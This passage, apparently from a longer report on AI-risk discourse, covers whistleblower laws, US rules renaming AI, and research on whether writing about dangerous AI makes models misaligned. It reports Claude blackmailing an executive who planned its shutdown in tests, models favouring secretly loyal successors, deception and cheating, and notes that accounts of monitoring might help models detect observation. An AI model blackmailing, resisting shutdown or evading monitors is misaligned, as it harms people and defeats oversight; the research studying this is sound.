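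If an employee shows that a report probably contributed to their punishment, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. This matters because employers can usually find another reason to dismiss someone. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with their directors every quarter.

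The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several gaps in the law. When a danger breaks no law, SB 53 protects only employees who report it and whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It is unclear how many people that includes. Contractors are not covered, although AI companies often hire them to test models. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve an AI helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, a small sum for a developer with revenue above $500 million, though the employee can also sue for damages.

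However, any employee can report a breach of the law, and SB 53 makes it illegal for the largest developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. Staff at these companies can therefore safely tell the authorities when their employer's public claims about its safety are untrue.

SB 53 protects employees only when they report to the authorities or to someone responsible within the company. It would not have protected Kokotajlo's public warning. Its whistleblower section also does not prohibit contracts that ban public criticism, as long as they allow the protected reports.

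The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more people. It would protect contractors and former employees as well as current ones, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). They could report security weaknesses, breaches of federal AI law, and a company's failure to respond to a specific danger to the public. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single senator can block, according to Colorado Public Radio's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026). The attempt failed, and if the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

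Congress could also weaken the protections that California has adopted. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a House proposal that would override for three years state laws on how companies build AI models. One sponsor's office said that California's safety law for the most advanced models would become a federal matter. The final wording would determine whether the law's whistleblower section survived.

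The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. The directive protects contractors and any relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. Unlike SB 53, it protects some people who go public, for instance if the authorities have not acted on their report of a breach, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. But someone who reports a danger that breaks no rule may have no protection, a gap California tried to close.

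There is little public evidence that anyone has used the new laws, but reports under SB 53 may stay confidential, so employees could be making them without the public knowing. OpenAI whistleblowers used an older law in July 2024, when they complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that the company's agreements illegally discouraged people from reporting to regulators.

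### Whether staff now speak more freely

Former employees have become more outspoken since 2024. In April 2025, twelve people who had worked at OpenAI asked a court to hear their objections to its plan to restructure as a more conventional business. That June, two watchdog groups published *The OpenAI Files*, a collection of concerns about the company's leadership and safety culture that drew partly on insiders' accounts (Nolan, 2025). In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked both it and OpenAI, and a colleague who still worked there supported him. It's hard to say how much the end of the non-disparagement clauses contributed, because public interest in AI and alarm within the companies grew over the same period.

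Current employees still have reason to be careful. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that hardly anyone can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that other employees will decide for themselves why it happened. SB 53's rule on evidence is meant for disputes like this, but it would probably not help her unless she had reported a breach of the law, because a chatbot's risk to children is unlikely to count as catastrophic under the act.

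OpenAI has also put legal pressure on critics who never worked for it. In 2025, while defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit to stop its restructuring, it sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53, said a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to his home while he and his wife were having dinner. He said OpenAI wanted the private messages he had exchanged about the bill with Californian legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

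Kwon replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the group. A company is entitled to ask whether its opponent in court is secretly paying its critics, but questions about money would have settled that. Messages to legislators about a safety bill have little to do with funding. Defending against a subpoena also takes time and money that a small nonprofit may not have. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, one of the groups behind *The OpenAI Files*, said that insurers refused to cover his organization after OpenAI's demand.

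Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded publicly that "this doesn't seem great". He prefaced the remark by saying that he was possibly risking his whole career.

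## Government rules on the words used for AI risk

Governments also employ AI researchers, and they pay or collaborate with many more at universities and companies. Since early 2025, the Trump administration has used this position to change the words these researchers use. It dropped "safety" and "fairness" from several official names and documents, and called for NIST, the US standards agency, to drop "misinformation". In September 2026, it ordered federal agencies to stop calling the technology "artificial intelligence".

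### Safety, fairness and misinformation

In 2024 NIST launched its AI Safety Institute and a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations to help work out how to measure AI safety. Members sign a cooperative research agreement, which lets a US federal laboratory share staff and equipment with outsiders but not give them money.

In March 2025 the magazine Wired reported that NIST had rewritten the agreement. The earlier version included "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills NIST expected of members. The new version left out all three, according to EMEA Tribune's reprint of the report, *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*. NIST now asked members to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It also removed the mention of developing tools to trace where content came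 from or to label synthetic content. Such tools can help people spot deepfakes.

Members could still study fairness and call it that. NIST had changed what it wanted help with. It wasn't paying members, so a researcher who ignored the new wording risked losing influence over federal standards more than income. But many universities in such a consortium also depend on federal grants, and their researchers could easily take the wording as a hint about what other agencies would fund.

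Language models can have political slants, so ideological bias is a reasonable thing to study, but that doesn't explain why fairness had to be removed. A hiring program that wrongly rejects qualified women costs employers money, whatever their politics.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and recommended that NIST revise its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems, "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The plan, whose text appears in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), presents this as a defence of free speech, and says the AI that the government buys should reflect truth and not "social engineering agendas". The concern is real, because a government that defines misinformation can press companies to suppress opinions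 it dislikes. However, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation. A companion document on generative AI does discuss it, so the recommendation may have been aimed at that document, although the plan mistakenly named the framework.

Edits to a voluntary framework can still have practical effects. Some companies have promised customers they will follow the framework, and *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, advised these companies to watch for changes. If NIST deletes a risk from the framework, a company may no longer have to check for it under such a contract.

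### From safety to security and innovation

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would no longer focus on societal issues such as bias and the spread of disinformation (Fortune, 2025). In June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*, US Vice President JD Vance had given the administration's reasons at a summit in Paris that February. He wanted rules that would foster AI instead of strangling it, and AI free from "ideological bias".

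A year later, NIST dropped "safety" from its consortium's name. NIST said the new name reflected "newly expanded goals", including innovation and adoption, and that the change would help it carry out the Action Plan, The National (2026) reported. The consortium would have six groups working on measurement and evaluation. Much of their work may be the same as before, since someone testing whether a model helps people build weapons can call the work safety, security or measurement science.

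The British change was more substantive. It resembles what critics of extinction warnings had feared, since an official body kept working on the most dramatic risks and dropped its work on bias. But it is weak evidence that the warnings caused this. The institute had studied severe risks since 2023 without dropping bias, and the government narrowed its work only days after Vance's speech, just after Britain and the United States had declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration on AI. A wish to stay close to Washington seems at least as likely an explanation.

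### The order to say "super intelligence"

Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States should replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. A week later, he instructed the whole executive branch to make the change by signing what the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists as an executive order.

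The full text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, says that agencies "shall use" the new term in correspondence, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. It adds that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old one. The order does not change statutes or require agencies to alter existing regulations, contracts or grants. It does not require anyone outside the government to use the term, and nobody can enforce the order in court.

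The order defines super intelligence as whatever existing law calls artificial intelligence. That covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, so the official term now includes software that recommends films. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026) concluded that the order changes the government's terminology but not which technologies the law covers. When NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) quoted the statutory definition for medical researchers, it had to replace "Artificial" with "[Super]". The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, which Congress could adopt or ignore.

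Agencies applied the order strictly. The Navy told its personnel not to "use or endorse" the old terms in any official capacity, according to *U.S. Navy Mandates Shift in All Official Communications* (2026). An internal NASA document, described in Space.com's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, covers websites, presentations and media interviews. It also applies to contractors and to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA. Staff may still write "machine learning", "large language models" and "chatbot", but not "SI, formerly known as AI", even temporarily. One employee said colleagues had started calling AI "the technology that must not be named".

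The White House said the new name better conveys what the technology can do. Public opinion was probably another reason. Hindustan Times reported that the change was meant to counter negative perceptions of AI, and cited a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails. Trump was resisting calls to slow AI down at the time. A later Hindustan Times article, *'Accuracy in language'*, says he first suggested the term to ease concerns about risk.

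If the aim were only accuracy, NASA's staff would be free to explain the change. A reader who sees "super intelligence" on a NASA page about a Mars rover will understand the page better if told that the term means AI. Forbidding the explanation makes the page less accurate, much as the religious test in English courts, which Mill attacked, excluded honest witnesses whom the courts should have heard.

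The new name also reuses a word that people debating AI's risks already needed for something else. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds the best human minds, the kind most extinction warnings are about. A participant in a NASA meeting worried that the change would confuse people, saying of the old and new terms, "They both are already separate things." Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) raised the same concern. Under the government's vocabulary, a bill to ban superintelligence sounds like a bill to ban chatbots and film recommendations. When Meta's chief AI officer warned that autumn that superintelligence was arriving, the news site Common Dreams explained that he did not mean Trump's word for AI.

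People can work around the problem by describing the system they mean, such as one that outperforms humans at nearly everything. This is a small inconvenience for a researcher writing a paper, but a bigger one for an official who has to brief the public on the risk in a few sentences without using the ordinary word for either technology.

### What US law allows

US law gives the government nearly complete freedom over its own words. In *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a Utah city with a Ten Commandments monument in its park did not have to accept a monument from another religious group, because permanent monuments in a public park express the government's own message. The government can also control what its employees say as part of their jobs. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Court ruled against a prosecutor who claimed that his superiors had punished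 him for a memo criticising a search warrant.

NASA can therefore tell its press officers to write "SI". These officers have much more protection when they speak as citizens about public affairs. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the Court sided with a teacher whom a school board had dismissed for writing to a newspaper about the board's handling of money.

The government has less freedom when it attaches conditions on speech to its funding. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a rule barring federally funded family planning projects from counseling patients about abortion. The clinics could still do so through separate projects they funded themselves. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving money to fight HIV adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The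 government could decide what its money paid for, but it couldn't make a group profess a belief that would bind it outside the funded work.

By that reasoning, an agency could probably require "SI" in reports it pays for, but it could not make a university give up "AI" altogether in return for a grant. Agencies also have wide freedom to choose which subjects they fund. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Court let an arts funder consider "general standards of decency", but warned that using subsidies to penalize disfavoured viewpoints would present a different case. An agency could probably fund research on cyberattacks instead of fairness, but it probably could not lawfully cancel a grant because the holder publicly disagreed with the administration about fairness. Many real decisions fall between these examples, and a researcher who has lost a grant may struggle to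 prove that their views were the reason.

The government has the least power over the speech of people who neither work for it nor take its money. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court ruled that public schools could not force children to salute the flag. A rule telling journalists to say "super intelligence" would almost certainly fail for the same reason.

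Trump has nevertheless tried to extend the term beyond the government. In October 2026 he wrote that the White House considered anyone who said "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY!" On 28 November he complained that the Fox News host Shannon Bream kept saying "artificial", and announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, would soon make his term mandatory, without saying for whom. According to IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'*, the SEC had announced no formal change by the next day. The Food and Drug Administration had already told companies that the order gave them no new duties when they submit information to the agency.

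The SEC does have some ways to pressure public companies. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) explained that SEC staff could issue guidance or question companies whose filings use the old term. A binding rule would probably require a formal process, including an estimate of its costs and benefits, and companies could challenge it as compelled speech.

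Companies challenging an SEC requirement to use the term "super intelligence" would have a good precedent. The SEC once required some companies to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", meaning free of minerals that finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that this violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can require businesses to disclose information about what they sell, but only if it is "purely factual and uncontroversial". The SEC would find it hard to call "super intelligence" uncontroversial when federal statutes still say "artificial intelligence".

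Calling people the enemy is an informal penalty and breaks no law by itself, but it would become a legal problem if an official backed it with regulatory power. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the officials dislike. So far the insult has had little visible effect on broadcasters. Bream kept saying "AI" the day after Trump's complaint, and several prominent conservatives defended her or mocked the new name.

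### Whether the rules change research

The more serious worry about official vocabulary is that researchers will stop studying certain subjects to protect their funding. That risk is small when an agency only replaces one word with another. In October 2026 the Presidential AI Challenge, a national competition for schoolchildren launched by First Lady Melania Trump, became the Presidential SI Challenge. MeriTalk's *NSF Offers Up to $100K in Funding for Presidential AI Challenge* (2026) describes extra grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university research, to help students take part and build AI tools. Applicants can do that work under either name.

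In April 2025 the NSF announced that it had cancelled grants that did not fit its priorities, including grants on misinformation and on diversity, equity and inclusion. Three months later, both were among the subjects that the Action Plan proposed removing from NIST's framework. A researcher who studies how chatbots spread falsehoods therefore had good reason to think that using the word "misinformation" in a grant proposal was risky, even though no rule forbade it.

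Finding out how many researchers changed course is harder. Counting uses of "fairness" in proposals would not be enough, because some researchers will have kept their project and renamed it, perhaps as research on "reliability", and others may have abandoned the subject before writing a proposal. In a good study, reviewers would read the proposals for their content and compare researchers who depend on federal money with similar ones who don't. They would also need to separate the effect of the wording from that of the cancelled grants, which gave researchers a much stronger reason to change course.

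The effect would be hard to see in NIST's consortium. FedScoop, which covers federal government technology, reported in 2026 that the consortium's work had been unclear since its creation, so outsiders would have trouble telling what its members stopped doing after March 2025.

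## Whether writing about dangerous AI makes AI systems more dangerous

In April 2025 a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems come to deceive the company that builds them. Some readers objected to the group writing the forecast down, rather than to the forecast itself, because future AI systems would learn from the text and might act it out. The group answered this criticism in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. Yudkowsky had a distantly related worry in 2010, when he banned discussion of Roko's basilisk partly to avoid giving future superintelligences a motive for blackmail. The newer argument relies only on facts about how companies train language models, not on an unusual decision theory.

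### How a model could learn misbehaviour from warnings

Companies train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, most of it from the internet. To do this well, it must learn how different kinds of people and characters tend to behave. In post-training, the company uses examples and rewards to make the model answer as a helpful assistant.

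A language model's pretraining text includes a great deal about AI, such as film plots about murderous computers, news of misbehaving chatbots, and papers on how an AI might trick its overseers. When a developer later tells the model that it is an AI assistant, the model may draw on this text to predict what an AI would do next. If most of the AIs in the text lie or resist being switched off, the model may too.

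Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out this hypothesis in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025). A "misaligned" AI here is one that acts against its developers' intentions. The text does not have to be true to have this effect, so a *Terminator* script could do as much damage as a careful paper. Much of this text therefore falls outside Bostrom's definition of an information hazard, which covers only true information.

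Turner wanted AI companies to test the hypothesis and change their training if it held up. He did not want people to stop writing, and thought self-censorship would make no difference because training sets contain trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). In the LessWrong discussion of his post, a commenter who was grateful for it expected others to use the idea as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against people who warn about AI. In *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, an article on the news site Transformer, Turner called the problem "pretty hypothetical".

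### The pretraining experiment

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran what they call the first controlled study of the hypothesis, reported in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained language models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text and a further 50 billion of higher-quality text, varying only what the text contained about AI. Each model cost about $35,000 to train and had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), making it far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

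The first model learned from the unaltered text. For the second, Tice and colleagues used a list of AI-related terms to remove 9.3% of the pretraining documents, and replaced them with more of the remaining text. For the third, they kept all the original text and added millions of machine-written articles, papers and stories, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a temptation and misbehaves. The fourth received the same proportion of documents in which the AI behaves well. Some other models received such documents only near the end of training.

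To measure behaviour, the researchers wrote 4,174 multiple-choice questions with the help of another AI. Each describes a situation and offers one aligned and one misaligned action. In a question based on *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor can give it the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers drew 2,671 questions from articles and podcasts about AI risk, and the added documents described similar situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect spreads to other situations.

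The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers before and after post-training. Every model received the same post-training. The figures after post-training are for questions asked without telling the model what role to play.

| Text about AI in the training data | Article questions, before | Textbook questions, before | Article questions, after | Textbook questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
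| Left as it was | 45 | 40 | 35 | 29 |
| Mostly removed | 31 | 22 | 31 | 25 |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Bad behaviour added at the very end | 74 | 68 | 46 | 39 |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 | 10 |
| Good behaviour added at the very end | 1 | 1 | 15 | 13 |

Random answers would score 50%, so the first model's 45% does not show that ordinary internet text made it lean towards deception. Adding examples of bad behaviour throughout training raised the figure by six points on the matching questions and did not change it on the others. But after post-training, that model gave fewer misaligned answers than the one trained on unaltered text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. The difference could also be due to chance, because they could train each model only once and their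 margins of error cover only changes in the wording and order of the questions.

The bad documents did much more damage when they came at the very end of training, and post-training removed only part of that damage. This is good evidence that the mechanism exists. It is weaker evidence against writing about dangerous AI, because companies choose what goes into the last stage of training, while essays and novels mostly end up in the first stage.

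The best figures for advocates of silence come from removing text about AI, which produced a fall from 45% to 31% on the article questions and from 40% to 22% on the textbook questions. But the list of terms flagged far more than warnings, including any document that mentioned large language models or named OpenAI, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from removing warnings. After post-training, the gap on the article questions was only four points.

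That gap widened to ten points when the researchers told the models "You are an AI assistant". The sentence raised the first model's misaligned answers from 35% to 41% but barely changed those of the model trained on little text about AI. Turner's hypothesis predicts this, since only the first model had learned much about how AIs are supposed to behave.

The documents about good behaviour produced the largest lasting change. Many of them describe an AI that considers a harmful action, and explain why the AI rejects it. A rule against describing AI deception would have prohibited those documents.

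A model that picks the honest option in a multiple-choice test may still act differently with access to real tools. One of the more alarming claims in an early draft of *Alignment Pretraining* has also failed to hold up. The draft reported that some models returned to the misbehaviour they had learned in pretraining after extra training on harmless tasks, such as coding. The effect disappeared with more data, and the researchers added a note saying they had been "mostly reading tea leaves".

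### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an experiment using the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's commercial systems. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on 230,000 about misbehaving AIs, and a third on neither. They then gave all three extensive training in reasoning, mostly on mathematics and code. They left out the usual safety training so that it would not hide the effect of the documents.

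On the questions written by Tice and colleagues, the copies ranked in the expected order, though their scores were closer together. The pattern did not hold in more realistic tests. Across seven tests of conversation, which included real ChatGPT exchanges that tended to produce deception, the copy trained on good behaviour and the copy trained on bad behaviour scored about the same on five, and each scored higher on one of the other two. Both did at least as well on every test as the copy trained on neither kind of document. When the copies worked as agents, carrying out tasks with some independence, their average scores did not differ significantly.

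Training on a large amount of text about misbehaving AIs made this model no worse in the situations that most resemble real use, and may have made it slightly better. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind make alignment a more prominent topic in what a model learns, which could help it learn good behaviour later. The company also cautions that the amount of text, about 340 million tokens, may have been too small, and that adding the documents earlier in training might have had a larger effect.

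Anthropic's researchers drew the more worrying conclusion that internet posts about "evil AI" were behind blackmail threats by their own model, Claude. In a 2025 test, Claude Opus 4 managed a fictional company's email, where it could read that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of scenarios that threatened its goals or existence, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about 'Evil AI' behind Claude's blackmail threats*. That figure is weak evidence of how Claude behaves in ordinary use. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point was to have something "visceral enough to land with people" when describing the risk to policymakers.

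*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the blackmail to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat, and so did not prepare Claude for situations where it could send emails and take other actions. The researchers think the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted the way pretraining had taught it that AIs act in such stories. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers then trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AIs. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

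The AI Futures Project had argued that pretraining matters little, because the same generation of Claude mostly behaved like the helpful assistant Anthropic had trained it to be. That argument is weakest in cases like the blackmail tests. Post-training may outweigh pretraining in the situations it covers, but a company cannot anticipate every situation.

Anthropic went further on X, where it wrote that the "original source" of the blackmail was internet text "that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Its experiments don't establish this. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs might reduce blackmail whatever caused it, and Kutasov and colleagues don't report training a model without text about evil AIs to see if the blackmail stopped. They say only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction.

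The statement was also convenient for the company. Futurism's *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason* asked why Anthropic could not take responsibility for its own model "rather than simply blaming the sum output of humankind", though Anthropic had conceded that its post-training "wasn't making it better". Elon Musk replied to the company's post, "So it was Yud's fault?", meaning Yudkowsky, and added, "Maybe me too." *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online* (Thubron, 2026) notes that a laughing emoji followed the first remark. Musk's joke was close to what the commenter on Turner's post had predicted.

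The two companies also got different results on how long such effects last. The benefits Anthropic saw persisted through further training with rewards, while most of the differences OpenAI measured did not carry over to realistic tests. Differences between the experiments could explain this. Anthropic's documents described the character and principles of a particular assistant, and the later training reinforced harmless behaviour. OpenAI's documents described various fictional AIs, and the later training rewarded correct answers to problems that had little to do with ethics.

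### Four ways to respond

If writing about dangerous AI does make AI systems more dangerous, people could write less about it, which would restrict public debate. Developers could also address the problem without restricting debate, by leaving such writing out of their training data, adding text about well-behaved AIs, or training the bad behaviour away afterwards.

It is also probably the least effective. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the documents about bad behaviour contained about 5.5 billion tokens. At 1.3 tokens a word, writers would have to publish more than 400,000 essays of 10,000 words each to match that, and the larger training sets of commercial models would dilute them further. The AI Futures Project calls its own scenario "a drop in the ocean" for this reason, and thinks any harm it does is much smaller than the benefit of getting people to think about where AI is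 heading.

Volume may not be the right measure, however. Research on sabotaged training data, cited by Tice and colleagues, suggests that an attacker needs roughly the same number of documents to corrupt a large model as a small one, though those documents are designed to do harm, unlike ordinary essays. Text about a named system may also have more effect, since a later version of that system might take it as a description of itself. The AI Futures Project describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude on invented documents saying that Claude constantly cheats at its tasks. The model became more likely to cheat, though even simple post-training aimed at its behaviour removed most of the effect.

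If reports about named systems are the riskiest kind of writing about dangerous AI, suppressing them would reduce the risk most but also do the most harm. People would have to stop reporting how a company's product failed, and its customers and regulators need that information more than they need fiction about dangerous AI.

Filtering leaves everything available to human readers. A developer can remove warnings from its own training data without asking anyone to stop writing, and website owners who discuss AI risk can try to block the programs that collect text, though no method is foolproof. But filtering is imprecise. The list that Tice and colleagues used removed a news report about a public discussion of military AI ethics, apparently because it mentioned a robot that looks for land mines. The filtered model lost only about one percentage point on average in tests of general ability.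 But those tests cover subjects like mathematics and following instructions, so they would not detect that a model had become useless to a student trying to understand the debate over AI risk or a researcher seeking help with safety work.

Tice and colleagues suspect that their filtered model had not learned the considerations that matter in high-stakes situations. On a personality test, it scored higher on traits such as narcissism than the model trained on unfiltered text, probably because it had learned little about how an AI should behave and so answered more randomly. They see a stronger case for narrow filtering, such as removing detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, since those accounts might help a model detect when it is being watched. This resembles withholding technical detail from a malicious reader, except that everyone can still read the text removed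 from the training data.

Adding good examples worked better than filtering in their experiment, and combining the two brought little further benefit after post-training. The models' scores on tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points. It is still unclear which kind of example works best. General fiction about kindly AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, helped these small models much less than documents about specific dilemmas did, whereas Anthropic had success with stories about everyday conversations. Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, also wants to improve the stories that models learn from, which gives writers an alternative to staying silent about dangerous AI.

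This remedy has two possible drawbacks. OpenAI points out that such training may teach a model to recognise when researchers are testing it, in which case its scores would improve more than its behaviour. A model trained on a million stories about trustworthy AIs might also give people an overly reassuring account of AI risk, which would distort public debate even without a ban on discussion.

Training bad behaviour away afterwards works, but it can hide the problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to its blackmail test, and the blackmail almost disappeared, but in situations unlike the test the model still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. In experiments on an earlier model, training on examples of an AI simply resisting temptation lowered the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning,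 the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a person facing a dilemma, lowered it to about 1%, and that model also did better in a broader assessment. Writing examples like these requires a developer to think openly and in detail about how an AI might go wrong.

### Whether a system that warnings could corrupt should exist at all

In *Should we avoid talking about AI dangers*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the call for silence. They argue that nobody should build an AI that becomes dangerous when people on the internet worry about it. If public concern makes a system less safe, they blame its developers for having "rolled an unworkable AI design", not the public for pointing this out. Their example is Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. By their account, one version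 called itself "MechaHitler", and the next version read the posts about this and also identified as MechaHitler.

This argument against a duty of silence is hard to answer. A safety plan that depends on everyone keeping quiet will fail, because someone will always talk. The developer also chooses the training data and can remove the offending text all at once, while a writer who avoids the subject removes almost none of it. A duty of silence would also most restrict the people with the most reason to criticise a system.

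But the argument concerns who should act, and it leaves open how large the effect is. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that companies build systems nobody should build. If what people wrote makes such a system slightly worse, the harm is real even if the company is to blame. A writer who cares about the outcome still has a reason to want the experiments done.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that the effect will not matter for a superintelligence. They say an AI clever enough to be dangerous can work out that resources are useful and that it can't achieve a goal after someone has shut it down. Their argument is convincing about what such a system would know, but less so about what it would be inclined to do. After Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to give ethical advice, it could still see that blackmail was an option, but it rejected the option as wrong.

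No one knows whether inclinations learned from text would survive in a much more capable system. The AI Futures Project expects pretraining to matter less as companies devote more of their computing power to later training, but Tice and colleagues cite evidence that the influence of pretraining grows with a model's size and the amount of data. A more direct test would be to remove only the warnings and the stories about evil AIs from a large model's training text, keep the technical material, and put the model through the full post-training that companies use today.

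## The April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home and calls for milder warnings

Some critics fear that warnings about AI will lead a few people to violence. This concern became urgent on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The fire damaged a driveway gate and hurt nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas who had allegedly written about humanity's "impending extinction". Within days, commentators blamed people who had warned that AI could kill everyone.

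### The allegations against Daniel Moreno-Gama

FBI agent Alexis Villalobos (2026) gave the federal government's account under oath in *Criminal Complaint*. She alleges that at about 3:37 a.m. Moreno-Gama threw the bottle at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns. At about 5 a.m. he reached OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair, and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a three-part document.

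The first part, "Your Last Warning", bore Moreno-Gama's name. In it, the writer said he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed the names and addresses of people who appeared to be AI executives, board members and investors. He explained that if he was going to urge others to kill, he "must lead by example". The second part discussed the risk of extinction from AI, and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived. Villalobos says Moreno-Gama apparently emailed a similar version to people at his former college the same day.

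None of this had been tested at trial. Such a sworn statement only has to show probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds for an arrest. Moreno-Gama also faces eight state charges, including the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, and Newsday (2026) reported that he pleaded not guilty on 5 May. His lawyer, Diamond Ward, has mostly disputed his intent. She said he had been peacefully campaigning about AI's dangers and acted in a mental health crisis, without "any desire to harm". Earlier she had called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).

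Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* describes a bail hearing where the two sides argued about this again. Ward said Moreno-Gama had sought treatment for psychosis and had started seeing a psychiatrist in February. The prosecutor, Heather Trevisan, said he had spent weeks planning to get a gun, drive from Texas and find Altman. Judge Kenneth Wine accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously mentally ill, but kept him in jail because there was clear and convincing evidence that he was a danger to the public. Wine did not rule on his guilt.

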